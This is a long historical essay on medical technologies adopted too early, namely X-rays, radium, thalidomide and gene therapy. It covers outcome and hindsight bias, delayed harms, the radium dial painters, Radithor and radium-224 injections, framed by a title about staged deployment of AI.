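# Useful technologies adopted too early: what the harm cost and what it suggests for deploying AI in stages

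## What makes an early use premature

Some technologies injured many of their first users, yet the ideas behind them proved sound years or decades later. The best-documented cases come from medicine, where doctors record who received a treatment and what happened to them. The four main cases are X-rays, radium, thalidomide and gene therapy.

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895, and within months experimenters were burning their skin with them. *Hazards of ionising radiation* (Doll, 1995) reports that cancers began to appear on their damaged hands about four years later, and that by 1959 a German memorial to people who had died from radiation work listed 360 names. Despite these harms, X-ray imaging became a routine part of medicine.

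In the 1910s and 1920s, some doctors treated patients with radium, by mouth or injection, and factories mixed it into glowing paint for watch dials. *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters* (Coursey, 2022) describes how young women who painted the dials took radium into their bodies and developed diseased jaws, anaemia and in some cases bone cancer. Since 2013, doctors in the United States and Europe have had an approved radium drug for prostate cancer that has spread to bone, according to *The Curies' element* (Franchi, Asti and colleagues, 2023).

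The German firm Chemie Grünenthal sold thalidomide as a sedative from the late 1950s, and doctors soon prescribed it for morning sickness. The drug caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 children (Vargesson, 2015, *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis*). Doctors now use it to treat multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and complications of leprosy.

Gene therapy delivers a working gene into a patient's cells, usually inside a modified virus. Science News' *How gene therapy overcame high-profile failures* reports that researchers treated almost 4,000 patients over about a decade with virtually no success, that a teenage volunteer then died in 1999, and that five of the 20 children in a European trial developed leukaemia. Gene therapies that work have since reached patients. In September 2026, the US drug regulator, the FDA (2026), approved one for Sanfilippo syndrome type A, an inherited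 childhood disease.

*Premature use* is the use of a technology for a purpose, or on a scale, that the knowledge and safeguards of the time could not justify, although the core idea later proved sound. *Justified early use* also comes before full evidence exists, but it is a reasonable choice given what people could know at the time, whatever the outcome. Premature use can be identified only in hindsight, because it depends on what later research finds. In 1925, for example, someone could have argued that radium tonics were unjustified, but could not have shown that they were premature rather than simply wrong.

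### Judging by what people could have known

Suppose a new drug exists for a lung infection that kills nine patients in ten. Of the patients who have taken it so far, half survived, and about one in twenty died of kidney failure that the drug caused. A hospital doctor explains this to a dying patient, who accepts the drug and dies of kidney failure. A spa doctor who knows the same figures gives the drug to ten healthy people as a tonic, and all ten are fine.

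The hospital doctor cut the patient's risk of death from 90 per cent to about 50 and was unlucky. The spa doctor exposed ten people to a one-in-twenty chance of death each, for a benefit that nobody had grounds to expect. That was reckless, and the survival of all ten is hardly evidence otherwise, because the chance of it was about 60 per cent (0.95 to the tenth power). If 10,000 people took the tonic, about 500 would die.

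Even people who accept this distinction find it hard to apply. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 per cent of people who had the operation died from it. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the odds were the same in both versions. The sample was tiny, and each student rated both versions. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the test with 692 people who each saw only one ending. The gap was larger, with ratings of 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure, and it persisted even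 among participants who said outcomes should not count.

Outcome bias of this kind usually occurs alongside hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how something ended to overestimate how likely that ending looked beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975. Baron and Hershey grant that a bad result can be a clue to what the decision maker knew, and that it should change the odds people assign in similar decisions later, but it doesn't make the earlier decision any worse.

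The England and Wales Court of Appeal applied the same rule in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954). In October 1947, two men lost the use of their legs after minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield. To prevent infection, the hospital had been storing its glass ampoules of spinal anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, and phenol had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. The first British warning of that danger appeared in a textbook in 1951. Lord Justice Denning said, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles," and the court cleared the anaesthetist of negligence.

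The court, however, asked what a competent anaesthetist of 1947 would have known, not just what this one knew. If only the anaesthetist's own knowledge had counted, the surest defence would have been to find out nothing. *Prediction and Explanation in a Postmodern World* likewise says that an evaluator should consider the information that the decision maker had "(or failed to obtain)". Philosophers have a more general version, which Guerrero (2007) calls the Ignorance Thesis in *Don't Know, Don't Kill*. It holds that a person who acts from ignorance is to blame for the act only if she is to blame for the ignorance. Guerrero attacks the thesis, but mainly for ignorance about right and wrong, and the medical cases mostly involve ignorance of fact.

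Disputes over whether a use was premature are often about what people could have known. By 1920 specialists knew that strong radium sources outside the body were dangerous, and Coursey describes a US government laboratory whose staff had regular blood tests for that reason. The investigators who examined the staff suspected damage to the bone marrow, but did not see that radium, a chemical relative of calcium, would settle in bone if swallowed. The facts needed to infer this were available, and whether a competent expert should have done so is a matter of judgement. With thalidomide, the record itself is disputed. Grünenthal maintains that it tested the drug by the standards of the time, while Vargesson notes continuing argument over which tests the company ran and when it learned of the danger.

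Changing moral standards raise a separate problem. ACHRE, the US Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, had to decide whether to judge experiments from 1944 to 1974 by the ethics of its own day or by the ethics of the period when they took place. Someone can judge past doctors by present-day ethics, for instance on consent, without blaming them for missing facts they could not have learned at the time.

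### Failures, frauds and bad luck

Some early medical technologies did harm and never became worth using. Thorotrast, an X-ray contrast fluid containing radioactive thorium, lodged in patients' livers and caused cancers there decades later. Lobotomy, an operation that cut connections in the frontal lobes of psychiatric patients, left many of them apathetic or disabled, and psychiatrists largely abandoned it once effective drugs arrived. More patience would have led doctors to drop both sooner, but no later date would have been a better time to adopt them.

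Whether a premature use is fraudulent depends on what its promoters believe. Herman Schlundt, a chemist who advised the dial-painting company in New Jersey, had swallowed radium himself to see how quickly it would leave his body, which suggests he was sincere. But company managers, with help from scientists and doctors, at first denied that radium was making the painters ill. A premature use that begins honestly can become dishonest when its promoters learn of the harm and keep selling.

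Some harm is bad luck. Researchers can have good prior evidence, use a careful dose and obtain real consent, and a participant can still die, just as the hospital in Chesterfield paralysed two men while trying to protect them from infection. Jesse Gelsinger's death in 1999 is harder to classify. He had volunteered for a trial meant to test safety, where some risk is unavoidable, but diet and medication already controlled his illness. Whether his death was due to bad luck or premature use depends on what the researchers could have known about their virus beforehand.

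### What later proof vindicates

*Vindication* means later proof of benefit, and it matters a great deal what the proof is about.

With X-rays, the premature use was the original one. Doctors wanted to see inside the body in 1896 and still do, but the shielding, exposure and training have changed.

Radium later proved useful in a different role. Research never showed that the radium tonics worked, but a modern drug containing radium-223 treats cancer. Radium-223 loses half its radioactivity in 11.4 days, while the radium-226 in the dial paint takes 1,600 years. The link to the early period is not entirely luck, since Alexander Graham Bell had proposed using radium against tumours as early as 1903.

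Gene therapy's later success mainly vindicates the underlying principle. An adenovirus (a relative of common-cold viruses) set off Gelsinger's fatal reaction, and many later treatments used a different, milder virus. The treatment of severe combined immunodeficiency, an inherited failure of the immune system, comes closer to vindicating the original use. The disease was among gene therapy's first targets in 1990, and European regulators approved a gene therapy for one form of it in 2016.

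Thalidomide is a difficult case because the uses that eventually succeeded were not among those first recommended. *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil* records that Grünenthal's 1956 leaflets recommended the drug for anxiety, poor concentration, premenstrual syndrome, tuberculosis and many other conditions, and encouraged pregnant women to take it. According to *Molecular Mechanisms of the Teratogenic Effects of Thalidomide*, doctors reported in 1965 that it relieved a painful complication of leprosy and in 1999 that it worked against myeloma, and US approvals followed in 1998 and 2006. A critic can therefore fairly object that thalidomide was not early at all, since no amount of waiting would have made it a good remedy for morning sickness.

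The objection is right about that indication (the illness or purpose for which a doctor gives a treatment). Thalidomide was premature only in the looser sense that a useful drug reached the wrong patients before anyone had tested its use in them. Even its present uses are safe only with strict controls. In Brazil, where leprosy patients have shared their tablets with others, more children have been born with the same malformations.

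### The right comparison, and the missing cases

Set against a world without X-rays, 360 deaths look like the price of an enormous benefit. That comparison excuses almost anything. The useful one is between early wide use and a use that was smaller, later or aimed at different people: X-ray work behind lead screens, dials painted by workers who did not swallow the paint, a sedative withheld from pregnant women. As a rough sum:

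*cost of prematurity = (harm from early wide use − harm from the narrower use) − (benefit from early wide use − benefit from the narrower use)*

The second bracket is there because caution also does harm. Withholding thalidomide in pregnancy leaves women with nausea and poor sleep, which is a small harm, but the harm from delaying gene therapy can be large. After the leukaemia cases, regulators let one European team enrol only one patient at a time. The first 14 patients took eight years, while parents of sick children with no other treatment were asking researchers for help.

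The four cases can also mislead because they were all selected for having done harm and later been vindicated. Imagine 100 treatments that doctors adopt early. Sixty do no serious harm and forty do, and later research vindicates ten of the forty. A history of harmful but vindicated technologies would include only those ten. Its readers couldn't learn from them how often early adoption does serious harm (40 times in 100) or how often a harmful treatment has a sound idea behind it (10 times in 40), because all ten were harmful and had a sound idea behind them. Persisting with a dangerous technology would look wiser than it is, because the history omits the thirty harmful treatments that were never vindicated. Early adoption would also look more dangerous than it is, because the sixty treatments that did no serious harm are missing. Such cases are easy to overlook because, as Baron and Hershey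 remark, people don't usually set up an inquiry into a decision that turned out well.

A history of radium that mentions only radium-223 makes the element's later medical use look more successful than it was. Doctors used another form, radium-224, to treat a chronic inflammatory disease of the spine until 2005, when they stopped because patients were developing leukaemia and other tumours.

### Reading the medical evidence

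Medical researchers guard against a similar mistake within a single study by using a *control group*, people who resemble the treated or exposed group but were not treated or exposed. Without one, a cluster of illness is hard to interpret. Doll gives an example from 1944, when a researcher named March compared the causes of death of American radiologists with those of other physicians. Leukaemia accounted for 4.57 per cent of 173 deaths among the radiologists and 0.44 per cent of more than 50,000 deaths among the other physicians.

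Dividing one figure by the other gives about ten. This is close to a *relative risk*, the risk in the exposed group divided by the risk in the control group, but March compared shares of deaths and did not count living doctors. A relative risk should be reported with the absolute numbers. Here the tenfold difference is based on about eight leukaemia deaths and amounts to roughly four extra leukaemia deaths in every hundred deaths.

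Radiologists may differ from other doctors in ways other than their exposure to radiation. A *randomised trial* avoids this problem by assigning the treatment by chance, so that the groups differ systematically only in whether they receive it. Franchi and colleagues describe one in which men with advanced prostate cancer received a hormone-blocking drug either alone or with radium-223. Adding radium-223 did not delay bone complications, and it led to more fractures. Even a treatment already shown to work can therefore be premature in a new combination.

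Such trials normally come late in a sequence of *trial phases*. In phase 1, researchers give a treatment to a few people, mainly to learn whether it is safe and what dose they can tolerate. In phase 2, they look for signs that it works, and in phase 3 they compare it with the usual treatment or a placebo in a much larger group. Passing phase 1 shows only that a few people tolerated the treatment for a limited time.

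*Dose* is the amount of an agent that a person receives, and most statements about safety mean little without it. A patient treated with radium-223 today receives six injections, four weeks apart, each producing 55,000 radioactive decays per second for every kilogram of body weight. The first X-ray workers had no measure this exact. Radiologists adopted a common measure of radiation dose only in 1928, and a recommended weekly limit followed in 1934, almost four decades after the first burns.

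## Harm that appears years later: X-rays and radium before 1940

*Latency* is the time between exposure and the first visible harm. X-rays caused some injuries within weeks and others after decades. People can respond to a burn that appears within days by shortening the exposure, standing further back or stopping. Early users learned to avoid most burns this way and concluded that they had dealt with the danger. But by the time a cancer appears twenty years after exposure, it is too late to reduce the patient's dose, and many other people have taken up the technology.

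### The first years of X-rays

The benefits of X-rays were obvious at once. In the spring of 1896 a miner shot Mike Kelher, the marshal of Central City, Colorado, and the bullet lodged close to his heart. Doctors in Denver were afraid to operate without knowing exactly where it was. An X-ray showed them, according to *Harry Buckwalter*, an encyclopedia entry on one of the two men who took the picture. The surgeons then decided, without having to cut Kelher open, that they could not remove the bullet, and he died.

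Hundreds of doctors obtained equipment within weeks of the discovery of X-rays, according to *Moments in Radiology History*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. No rules limited who could buy it, and photographers and electrical engineers used it as well as surgeons. To check that a tube was ready, an operator held his own hand between it and a fluoroscope, a screen that glows under X-rays, and waited for his finger bones to appear.

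Injuries followed almost immediately. Doll describes an experimenter who lost a patch of hair by trying to detect a coin through his head, and another man who exposed his abdomen to the rays for two hours a day and developed pain and diarrhoea. His symptoms cleared after a fortnight in the country, returned when he resumed work, and disappeared once he shielded himself with lead. This was close to a controlled experiment on one person, and it was in print by 1897. Specialists still disagreed about the cause, with some blaming electric charges and others ultraviolet light, ozone or particles of platinum from the tube. Most did not accept that the rays themselves did the damage until after 1900, when Robert Kienböck tested them on rats and William Rollins, in Boston, confirmed the result.

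The argument over what caused the burns mattered in practice, because anyone who blamed electricity would look for a better generator and might see no need for a lead screen.

### A doctor's own health as evidence

In February 1898, G. H. Stover, who taught medicine at the University of Denver, read a paper called *A Protest against the Fear of Dermatitis* to the local medical society. He complained that public alarm about X-ray burns was hampering surgeons. A Denver operator, who had reportedly been burned himself, had begun asking patients to sign a waiver. Stover thought this would only frighten them. He said a doctor might almost as reasonably demand a waiver before giving calomel, a mercury medicine that had made some patients lose their teeth.

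He blamed the burns on poor apparatus, long exposures and placing the tube too close to the body, but above all on the kind of current. He saw no danger if a competent operator used a static machine instead of an induction coil. As evidence, he cited his own exposure. He had stood with his chest a couple of inches from the tube about thirty times, for fifteen minutes each time, while others watched his heart, a total of about seven and a half hours. He also often put his face near the tube to show visitors a living skull, and he said he had not felt "the slightest ill effects".

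Stover was right that time and distance largely determine whether X-rays burn the skin, but he was wrong about the current, and his reasoning made that error hard to discover. When a colleague in Brooklyn told him of six or eight burns from static machines, Stover blamed the wrong sort of discharge. If every burn is taken as a sign of misuse, no number of burns can show that proper use is dangerous. His own good health was also weak evidence of safety, because one man can easily escape a risk of, say, one in fifty. In 1898 nobody had used X-rays for much more than two years, so he could not have seen any harm that took longer to appear.

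Many of his colleagues reasoned similarly. *Radiation Evangelists* (2020), a history of early radiation treatment, describes self-exposure as one of the most common responses among therapists who worried about their patients. They felt a risk was excusable if doctor and patient shared it equally. They were sincere, but exposing themselves harmed a second person and left both doctor and patient unaware of how large the risk was.

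Slower injuries were already developing. Herzig (2001), in *In the Name of Science*, describes Clarence Dally, a glassblower in Thomas Edison's laboratory who began working with X-rays in 1896. By 1900 Dally had lost his eyebrows, eyelashes and the hair on the front of his scalp. His hands were swollen and painful, and he kept switching between them so that he could continue working. In 1902 doctors found cancer in his left hand and amputated the hand. He eventually lost both arms, and he died in October 1904. Elizabeth Fleischmann-Ascheim, a San Francisco radiographer famous for her pictures of wounded soldiers, died the following year. By 1911 doctors had reported more than fifty cancers caused by X-rays.

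### How many died, and how long it took

Fifty cancers could mean a small risk or a terrible one, depending on how many people were using X-rays, and nobody had counted them. Kemerink, van Engelshoven and colleagues (2015), in *Early X-ray workers*, worked out an estimate. They began with a German memorial book containing the biographies of 404 people who had died from radiation work, and added eight Dutch victims. Then they compared the names with early membership lists of the American and German X-ray societies, using a method that ecologists use to count wild animals:

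*all users ≈ people on the society's list × (future victims at work that year ÷ future victims on the list)*

Suppose that 40 future victims were working in a country in some year, and that 10 of them appear on a society's list of 150 members. The list then seems to include about a quarter of all users, so there were about 600 users in total. The method assumes that future victims were as likely to join the society as other users, which was only roughly true.

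On this basis the United States had about 268 medical X-ray users in 1900 and 609 in 1903. Kemerink and colleagues calculated a beginner's risk of eventually dying from radiation by dividing the number of future victims who began work each year by the number of all beginners. For the United States in 1900–1903 that was 2.5 divided by 118, or 2.1 per cent. For Germany in 1905–1908 it was 1.3 per cent. The risk was between 10 and 25 per cent for people who began in 1896 and close to zero for those who began in 1935.

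The 1896 figure is the least reliable because no membership lists exist for that year. The estimate depends on assuming that the number of users grew steadily, and Kemerink and colleagues call it "somewhat speculative". The figure for 1935 may be too low, because a memorial book includes only deaths that somebody blamed on radiation. Some of the leukaemia deaths that March counted among American radiologists may be missing from it.

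In the biographies of victims who died of skin cancer, chronic dermatitis, a lasting inflammation of the skin, appeared on average 8.5 years after the person first used X-rays. Cancer or the loss of a finger came after 19.5 years, and death after 30.4. Individual cases varied widely. The first victim died in 1900, while Friedrich Dessauer, who started experimenting at 15, lived to 81 and had more than 100 operations. The newspaper report *X-Ray Martyr* describes Arthur Stow, who began X-ray work at a London hospital at 19 and fell ill in 1902. His doctors did not recognise the dermatitis until 1906, and he died in 1934.

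Nobody could have known these averages at the time. In 1911 a German doctor named Hesse collected the cases recorded so far and found that cancer appeared after an average of 9 years and death after 9.5. His averages left out cancers that would take 20 years to appear, because X-rays had been known for only about 15. Early estimates of latency are nearly always too short for this reason, and they are most misleading when the true latency is long.

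Some operators who had worked for years without injury decided that they were naturally insensitive to X-rays. Their dermatitis could begin long after they had cut their exposure to an acceptable level, and quitting the work at that point did little good.

### How far use can spread in the meantime

Suppose the number of users doubles every *D* years and harm takes *L* years to appear. If *N* people are using a technology today, then by the time they begin to fall ill the number of users will be

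*N × 2^(L/D)*

With *D* = 2 and *L* = 8, the multiplier is 2^4, or 16. By the time the first cases appear, fifteen more people have started for each person in the original group. Half of all users started within the last two years and may look healthy for another six years.

The inputs are plausible. The American estimates double from 268 users in 1900 to 536 in 1902, and chronic dermatitis took about eight years to appear on average. But the doubling did not last. Kemerink and colleagues treat growth as roughly linear, and if 118 people had joined the original 268 each year, there would have been about 1,200 users after eight years, or 4.5 times as many. With a latency of 20 years, the formula gives a factor of 1,024. No group of X-ray workers grew nearly that much, because a profession eventually runs out of recruits.

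Using the average latency also overstates the wait, since some people fall ill early. The first skin cancers appeared about four years after Röntgen's discovery, and doubling every two years gives a factor of only 4 over that time. But a few early cases are seldom conclusive. Time spent arguing counts as much as biological delay, so if experts then argue about the cause for another four years, as they did over the burns, the total wait is again eight years and the factor is back to 16.

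Slower growth or a test that revealed harm sooner would reduce the factor. In practice, X-ray workers mostly reduced the dose each of them received, which the formula leaves out.

### Why the risk fell

Kemerink and colleagues attribute the decline to changes in both equipment and behaviour. Behaviour seems to have changed first, because most of the fall had happened by about 1900, before any official code and well before manufacturers sold a shielded tube. Simple changes most likely explain it: shorter exposures, more distance, and fewer hands in the beam. By 1898, according to Stover, exposures of an hour and a half were no longer necessary.

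Lead shielding was available early but spread slowly. Rollins designed a box for the tube, lined with lead paint and open at only one point, and recommended lead aprons. According to AuntMinnie, most users in the first two decades neither heard of his ideas nor took other precautions. Unshielded work in 1905 is still harder to defend than the same work in 1896, when nobody knew what caused the burns. Some people were injured even though they protected themselves. *Alban Köhler, the pioneer of osteoradiology* reports that Köhler, a radiologist, stood behind a lead-shielded wall from 1905 but developed thickened skin on his fingers and toes. His friend Heinrich Albers-Schönberg, who had shown in 1903 that X-rays damaged rabbits' testes, was wearing protective armour by 1905 but lost his left hand in 1910. Exposure before they took precautions is a plausible cause in both cases.

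In the German lists, the share of people who later became victims was 2.8 times as high among those who made and sold the equipment as among doctors. Some of these suppliers had demonstrated tubes to buyers by exposing themselves.

In 1913 William Coolidge of General Electric introduced a more controllable tube, in a metal housing that let the beam out through one opening. Within about ten years it had replaced most of the bare glass tubes. But the First World War interrupted this improvement. Armies installed large numbers of X-ray sets, and the operators, who were often poorly trained, used live fluoroscopy to save the time and cost of developing film. Kemerink and colleagues find that the number of future victims rose slightly among people who started working with X-rays in those years.

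Official protection came later still. In 1915 the Röntgen Society in Britain recommended a code of practice, but few people seem to have followed it. A British committee published fuller recommendations in 1921, and an international congress adopted them, with small changes, in 1928. A weekly limit came in 1934. It was one rad, a unit for the energy that radiation deposits in tissue.

That limit was strict enough to prevent visible injuries. According to modern figures that Kemerink and colleagues cite, about 6,900 rad, spread over time, causes lasting skin damage in half of the people who receive it. At one rad a week, a person would need more than 130 years to receive that dose. Doll explains that specialists of the period generally thought that preventing visible tissue damage would also prevent cancer. They were repeating Stover's mistake, despite having far better evidence. The leukaemia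 figures of 1944 were the first human statistics to suggest that the limit might not be enough.

### Radium outside the body and inside it

Radium's effects also first showed as burns. *Priority for radium therapy of benign conditions and cancer* recounts that Henri Becquerel was burned by accident by a source in his jacket pocket. Such burns suggested that radium might destroy tumours as well as healthy skin, and it did. X-rays and radium visibly shrank growths long before anyone understood how, and *Radiation Evangelists* traces both the successes and the disasters of early treatment to this gap between visible results and understanding. Heber Robarts, the first president of the American Roentgen Ray Society, took up radium partly because he hoped to treat the cancer that X-rays had given him, and his work with radiation killed him.

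A doctor treating a tumour typically placed a sealed container holding a few milligrams of radium against the growth or inside it, and later removed the container. The dose was high, but it was confined to a small area and a limited time, and the patient's disease was likely to be fatal without treatment.

*Mild radium therapy* was a different practice, whose supporters gave radium by mouth or injection for rheumatism, high blood pressure and metabolic disorders. They called it mild because they used micrograms, about a thousandth of the amount in a tumour source. The American Medical Association approved radium products for internal use in 1914 and withdrew its approval in 1932.

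The comparison by weight was misleading because the body retains some of the radium a patient swallows, building it into the mineral of bones and teeth in place of calcium. There it gives off alpha particles, which lose all their energy within a fraction of a millimetre. The wall of a sealed source stops them, but in bone they strike the living cells next to the deposit, including those that make blood. Radium-226 decays so slowly that a patient who stops taking it continues to receive a dose for life. The modern cancer drug relies on the same uptake into bone, but its radium-223 is short-lived.

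### The dial painters

A company in Orange, New Jersey, later called the U.S. Radium Corporation, employed as many as 250 young women at its wartime peak to paint luminous dials, some of them only 15. They drew the brush between their lips to get a fine point for small watch faces, a habit the factory encouraged, and swallowed a little paint each time. Most stayed for only a few years. Coursey gives the example of Grace Fryer, who left in 1920 and consulted a dentist, Theodor Blum, in 1924. Blum found her jaw wasting away, had never seen anything like it, and suspected the paint.

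Doctors identified the cause faster than they had with X-ray cancers because the disease was unusual, the victims had worked in the same place, and radium could be detected in their bodies. Harrison Martland, the county medical examiner, tested for radium with an electroscope, an instrument in which a charged metal leaf falls faster when radiation is present. He held it above a patient's chest and also tested patients' breath, because radium decays into radon, a gas that people exhale. In June 1925 he helped perform an autopsy on the company's chief chemist, Edwin Leman, and found raised levels of radium in several organs.

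By 1931 Martland had recorded 18 deaths from the disease among about 800 women who had worked at the factory. All 18 had worked there for more than two years. Five had died of bone sarcoma, a cancer that accounted for 0.1 per cent or less of deaths in ordinary autopsy records. Doll calls this comparison "hardly fair". Martland counted only deaths he had already attributed to the work, in young women who would seldom have died of anything else. Doll still accepts that the work caused the sarcomas, because every tumour grew in bone already badly inflamed.

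The company hired experts to show that the women had other illnesses. In 1927 Fryer and four former colleagues sued, and their lawyer, Raymond Berry, had the body of another painter, Amelia Maggia, exhumed. She had died in 1922, and her remains contained 48.4 micrograms of radium. In April 1928 scientists working for the company examined the five women and reported no radium. Elizabeth Hughes, a physicist working for Berry, made her own measurements with the chemist Alexander Gettler and found that at least one of the women was radioactive. She then had each woman breathe over a screen of zinc sulphide, which sparkles when alpha particles hit it, and the breath of all five produced sparks.

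In court, the company's lawyer got Hughes to admit that she was a housewife with small children who had not worked in a laboratory for five years. He also pressed her for the smallest amount her instrument could detect, so that he could call the women's contamination insignificant. This was a clever tactic because nobody yet knew how much radium a body could safely hold. The company settled in June 1928 without admitting liability. In November it tried again to show that the women were free of radium, but Gioacchino Failla, an independent expert assisting its scientists, found all five radioactive. When Berry settled another painter's case in 1930, he had to agree to bring no more claims against the company.

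Glowing dials were useful, particularly to the armed forces, but painters did not need to lick their brushes to a point to make them. Factories had largely ended the practice by 1927 and went on painting with radium for decades, under tighter precautions. Most of the harm could therefore have been avoided if factories had accepted a slightly blunter brush.

### Radithor, and what regulators could do

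William Bailey began selling Radithor from East Orange, the next town, in 1925, the year Martland found radium in the factory's workers. Each half-ounce bottle held distilled water with at least one microcurie each of radium-226 and radium-228, and cost a dollar. Bailey advertised it for more than 150 conditions, mainly tiredness and impotence, and sold over 400,000 bottles. He also offered $1,000 to anyone who could prove that a bottle contained less radium than he claimed, according to ORAU's *Radithor (ca. 1928)*, a history of the product. Nobody ever collected the money, and the bottles did contain the radium he advertised.

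Eben Byers, a steel magnate and former US amateur golf champion, injured his arm in 1927, and a Pittsburgh physician, C. C. Moyar, recommended Radithor. From that December Byers drank about three bottles a day for two years, roughly 2,000 in all. He felt invigorated at first, sent cases to business colleagues and gave it to his racehorses. He stopped in 1930, when his teeth began to fall out. By the time a government investigator visited him, surgeons had removed nearly all of his upper jaw and most of the lower one, and holes were forming in his skull. He died in 1932. Moyar denied that radium was responsible, telling reporters that he had drunk as much of it as Byers or more and was "51 years old, active and healthy".

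Stover had argued the same way in 1898, when X-rays were new and nobody had seen a delayed cancer. Moyar had much less excuse, because newspapers had covered the dial painters' case for years and the women had swallowed the same element he was prescribing. A doctor who gave radium for arthritis in 1914, with the approval of the American Medical Association, could at least say that nobody had yet reported this kind of injury, but by 1928 a seller or doctor who read the newspapers could no longer say so.

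US officials had few powers to intervene. Before 1938 no federal law required a manufacturer to show that a drug was safe before selling it. The Federal Trade Commission could act against false advertising, and in December 1931, after hearing from Byers, it ordered Bailey to stop claiming that Radithor was harmless or cured anything. The order did not forbid him to sell radium. In the early 1930s he was running three more companies with radioactive products. When they failed, he blamed the Depression, not the commission.

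The Public Health Service was reluctant to confront the radium industry. Under pressure from the public and from Alice Hamilton, a specialist in industrial disease at Harvard, it held a conference in December 1928 and then examined hundreds of radium workers and a comparison group. It published the results in 1933, nine years after Fryer's visit to the dentist. Workers who started before 1927 carried up to 11.3 micrograms of radium. Those who started later, when factories discouraged lip-pointing, still carried up to 3.5 micrograms. Discouraging lip-pointing had not been enough, since workers could also breathe in radium dust and radon.

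In 1941, a federal handbook finally set a limit of 0.1 micrograms of radium in the body. The nine men who wrote it chose a level they would be comfortable with if their own wives and daughters were the workers, but they left that reason out of the published text. Amelia Maggia's remains had contained almost 500 times the limit. A bottle of Radithor held about ten times the limit, although the body would have kept only part of it.

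## How the patient's illness changes the judgement: radiation after 1940

The 1941 limit on radium in the body protected workers, who gained nothing from the exposure. Patients may benefit from radiation, so the acceptable risk depends on their illness, the other treatments available and how long they are likely to live. After the Second World War, doctors injected patients with two short-lived forms of radium, first radium-224 and later radium-223. Both collect in bone and release nearly the same energy per atom as they decay. Radium-224 caused bone cancer in some children treated for tuberculosis. Radium-223 extends the lives of men with advanced prostate cancer, even though their bone marrow receives more radiation than that of many radium-224 patients did.

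### Radium-224 for children with tuberculosis

Radium-224, which early doctors called thorium X, loses half its radioactivity in under four days. Doctors tried injecting it before the First World War, but the practice declined after two patients died of acute radiation sickness. *History and current uses of 224Ra in ankylosing spondylitis and other diseases* (Wick and Gössner, 1993) traces its revival in Germany to a doctor named Troch, who relied on an old theory that diseased cells have reversed electrical polarity. He combined radium-224 with traces of platinum and a red dye, called the mixture Peteosthor, and introduced it at a tuberculosis sanatorium he ran after the Second World War. Between 1946 and 1950 about 2,000 people received it, most of them children and adolescents. Some had injections twice a week for months or years.

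Tuberculosis of the bone can cripple or kill, so a doctor could have defended a considerable risk given good reason to expect a benefit. But other clinicians could not confirm the improvements Troch reported. *Treating infections with ionizing radiation* (van Dijk, Lemans and colleagues, 2020) reports that high doses of radium-224 killed tuberculosis bacteria in the laboratory but not in living bodies. Researchers had also discovered the antibiotic streptomycin in 1943, so an alternative was on its way.

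By 1950, the paediatrician Heinz Spiess had rejected Peteosthor on experimental and clinical grounds. He later tried to trace 53 children who had received it in 1948 and 1949. In *Schwere Strahlenschäden nach der Peteosthorbehandlung von Kindern* (1956), he reported on the 47 he found. Most had stunted growth. Eleven had developed tumours, mainly bone sarcomas, and nine of them had died. Doctors stopped using the drug to treat bone tuberculosis in 1956.

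Spiess and his colleagues went on to follow 899 patients for decades. The patients had received an average of 0.66 megabecquerels (MBq) per kilogram of body weight. One megabecquerel is a million radioactive decays per second. *Incidence of Malignant Diseases in Humans Injected with Radium-224* (Nekolla, Walsh and Spiess, 2010) reports 57 malignant bone tumours among them. Wick and Gössner would have expected 0.3 in a group of that size. Their breakdown by age, made when the count was 56, shows tumours in 38 of 218 children and adolescents (17 per cent) and 18 of 682 adults (2.6 per cent). Other cancers became noticeable later. By the end of 2007 there had been 270 of these, compared with 192 expected from regional cancer records. The 270 included 32 breast cancers, where about ten would have been normal.

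Troch could have known that radium causes bone cancer, because Martland had reported the dial painters' sarcomas about fifteen years earlier. The one respectable counterargument was that nearly all the evidence came from long-lived radium, and specialists believed that only prolonged irradiation produced such tumours. A substance that almost disappears within a month might therefore have seemed safe.

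That turned out to be wrong. The first bone tumours appeared about four years after the injections began, much as they had in the dial painters. The short half-life affected only how late tumours appeared. The last radium-224 bone tumour came after 33 years, while one dial painter developed hers after 63. Giving the same total amount in smaller injections over a longer period caused more bone tumours, according to *Obituary*, Nekolla and Walsh's tribute to the radiation researcher Albrecht Kellerer.

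Someone who began using Peteosthor in 1946 had some excuse for misjudging the danger. It is much harder to excuse injecting hundreds of children without first checking that the drug worked, or continuing to use it after 1950.

### The same drug for a painful spine

Some of Troch's patients had ankylosing spondylitis, a painful inflammation that gradually stiffens the spine and usually begins around age 20. Radium-224 did seem to help them. From the 1950s, German orthopaedic hospitals gave adults with the disease much smaller amounts, typically ten weekly injections of 1 MBq, and reported that the great majority had at least moderate pain relief. So in 1952 a doctor had a fairly good reason to give a low dose to an adult in constant pain, but little reason to give radium-224 to a child with tuberculosis.

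Researchers began a study of these lower-dose patients only in 1971. The Wick study, named after its lead researcher, covered 1,471 people treated between 1948 and 1975, who had received an average of 0.17 MBq per kilogram. It compared them with 1,324 patients who had the same disease but had received neither radioactive drugs nor X-rays. Lassmann and Eberlein (2023), in *Comparing absorbed doses and radiation risk of the α-emitting bone-seekers*, summarise the results after about 25 years:

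| Group | Leukaemias observed | Expected from the general population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radium-224 | 21 | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Comparison group | 12 | 7.5 | 1.6 |

The comparison group also had more leukaemia than expected, by a ratio of 1.6. Wick and Gössner suspected the painkillers and other drugs that these patients took. If the treated group would have had the same ratio without radium, about 11 of its 21 leukaemias would have occurred anyway, and radium accounts for roughly ten. That is about seven extra cases per thousand patients over a quarter of a century. An adult in severe pain might reasonably accept such a risk, though nobody could have given a patient that figure in the 1950s.

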